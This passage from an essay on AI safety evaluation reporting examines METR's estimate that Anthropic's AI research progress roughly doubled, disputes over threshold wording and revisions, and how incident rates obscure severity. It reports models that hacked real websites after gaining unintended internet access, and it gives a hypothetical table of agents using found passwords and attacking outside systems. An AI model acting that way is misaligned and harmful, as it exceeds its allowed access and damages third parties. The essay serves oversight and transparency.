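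The measured ratio can take any value, but values above and below 2 have different consequences. Anthropic uses the threshold to define "highly capable" models, and it promises to delay their development in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors and can't yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. Without a number, it would be easy to keep deciding that models weren't yet highly capable.

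#### METR's estimate

METR staff spent eleven weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the index rose 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterward. The figures below come from two other accounts of METR's examination, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

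| Evidence | Speed of progress relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report | 1.97 |
| METR's overall judgment for October 2026 | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

An evaluator who treated 2 as a margin would call this inconclusive, because the main interval includes 2 and the data neither establish a doubling nor rule it out. The next step depends on who bears the burden of proof. The trigger hasn't fired if it requires the whole interval to be above 2, but it has if only an interval entirely below 2 would prevent it from firing. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", doesn't settle which rule applies.

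The interval is also too narrow because, as Brinsa notes, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces the estimate from at least 1.5 to about 1.7 in two of Anthropic's earlier documents, and then to 1.9 once METR included recent unreleased models. He says that with public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic also progressed rather slowly before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger than it is.

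#### The dispute over the August report

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

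METR seems right about this. An estimate of 1.97 with wide uncertainty is on the "no" side of the cutoff, but a reader told only "no" will picture an estimate much further from it. The public sentence was defensible as a verdict, but it left out the distance to the cutoff and the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The October estimate alone can't show how close the July models were to it.

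After METR published its assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's securities filing from the same week said only that the company "may imminently meet" it.

Part of the confusion was over what to measure. An early 2026 version of the policy could have meant doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress. Cotra's rough model suggests that doubling overall progress might take a speed-up of about 10 times in researchers' labour, because experiments also need computing power and new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. If the policy had meant productivity, the polls would put Anthropic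 far past a doubling, though METR treated them as very loose evidence.

#### Changing the threshold

Anthropic revised the threshold again on July 8, a week before the date its August report covers. The revised threshold excludes cases in which progress is steady or slowing but would have been much slower without AI. In the changelog, Anthropic explains that it made this change because such a trend might simply continue, and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revision makes little difference to METR's finding, because METR found that progress itself had sped up.

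Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects to this kind of revision in general. He expects that when a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, the company will move the threshold. He wants companies to honour thresholds even then, because the point was to agree on them in advance. A defender in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* grants that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but replies that AI changes too fast for rigid ones and that people should judge each revision on its merits. Anthropic had already loosened the link between thresholds and action by replacing a binary trigger for stopping training with more flexible responses, as Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

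Both sides could get some of what they want if the company published the measurement under both the old and new wording whenever it changed a threshold. Readers could then see whether a different verdict came from a change in the model or in the threshold.

At present, outside readers mostly can't check how a safety evaluation turns measurements into verdicts. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, to avoid speeding up competitors. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent outsiders from trying another cutoff or baseline on that evidence.

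Anthropic's risk ratings, like other categories, can hide changes from readers who track only the ratings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that the rating for automated research stayed at "low" although Anthropic had become less confident in it, partly because its best tests no longer distinguished between models.

### Incident counts and severity

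Developers publish a system card with most new models, and it often gives the share of test runs in which the model did something forbidden. The share is useful for comparing versions, but it may combine trivial and serious incidents. Suppose two versions each break a rule in 30 of 1,000 test runs:

| Most serious action in the run | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file outside its folder | 28 | 5 |
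| Used a password it had found | 2 | 20 |
| Attacked an outside system | 0 | 5 |
| **Any incident** | **30 (3%)** | **30 (3%)** |

Both versions have a 3% incident rate, and only the breakdown shows that Version B is much more dangerous. Bizer and colleagues' separate count of "sentinel" dosing errors serves the same purpose.

A case from Anthropic's August risk report shows how a rate can make rare but serious incidents look negligible. Mowshowitz recounts that models in one evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that this led to three incidents in which they hacked real websites. That is about one in 47,000, or 0.002%. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, so it evidently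 didn't judge them by their frequency.

The rate is also imprecise. If the runs were independent, three incidents would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000. Six incidents in the same number of runs of a later version would not be enough to show that its rate was different. For events this rare and serious, a description of each one is more useful than a comparison of rates. The description should cover what the model was trying to do, what it reached, whether it stopped by itself, and who noticed.

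It matters who noticed an incident because incidents are counted only if somebody finds them. Anthropic found these three in a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. A lower count in the next report could mean safer models or a less thorough search, so that report should also state how many runs people or monitoring software examined, and how closely.

### What to report

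Readers can answer most of the audit questions if an evaluation reports the following six items. The loan agent's figures assume 275 quotes from each version and an observed rise equal to the true rise. The last column shows what a study of emergent misalignment could report.

| Item | Loan agent | Misalignment study |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Average quoted rate | Share of coherent answers that score below 30 for alignment |
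| Cutoff and reason | 12%, the lender's cap, fixed before the update | 30 and 50, taken from earlier studies, with the judge's name and full instructions |
| Full distribution | Above 11%: 10.6% → 22.7%. Above 11.5%: 3.0% → 8.5%. Above 12%: 0.6% → 2.3% | Answers in each ten-point band, with separate counts of incoherent answers, refusals and code |
| Signed change, with interval | +0.40 points (90% interval +0.29 to +0.51) | Trained model's rate minus the original model's, and the same for the average score |
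| Noise floor | Repeated quotes for one application have a standard deviation of 0.3 points | Variation in the original model's rate over repeated runs |
| Margin | 0.2 points in either direction | Largest rise that the researchers would treat as negligible, declared before training |

Evaluators most often leave out the distribution of scores, though reporting it usually takes no extra work because they needed the scores to calculate the rate. If they release the individual scores, readers can plot the distribution themselves. Where privacy or commercial secrecy prevents that, counts in five or six score bands reveal much less about any single case and still let readers try other cutoffs.

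A company that has to keep its measurements secret can still publish the estimate, its interval and the trigger. "About 1.9 times the earlier rate, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 and a trigger at 2" is hardly longer than "not yet by a factor of 2". An outside reviewer with access to the full data can try other cutoffs and baselines and publish whether the verdict changes.
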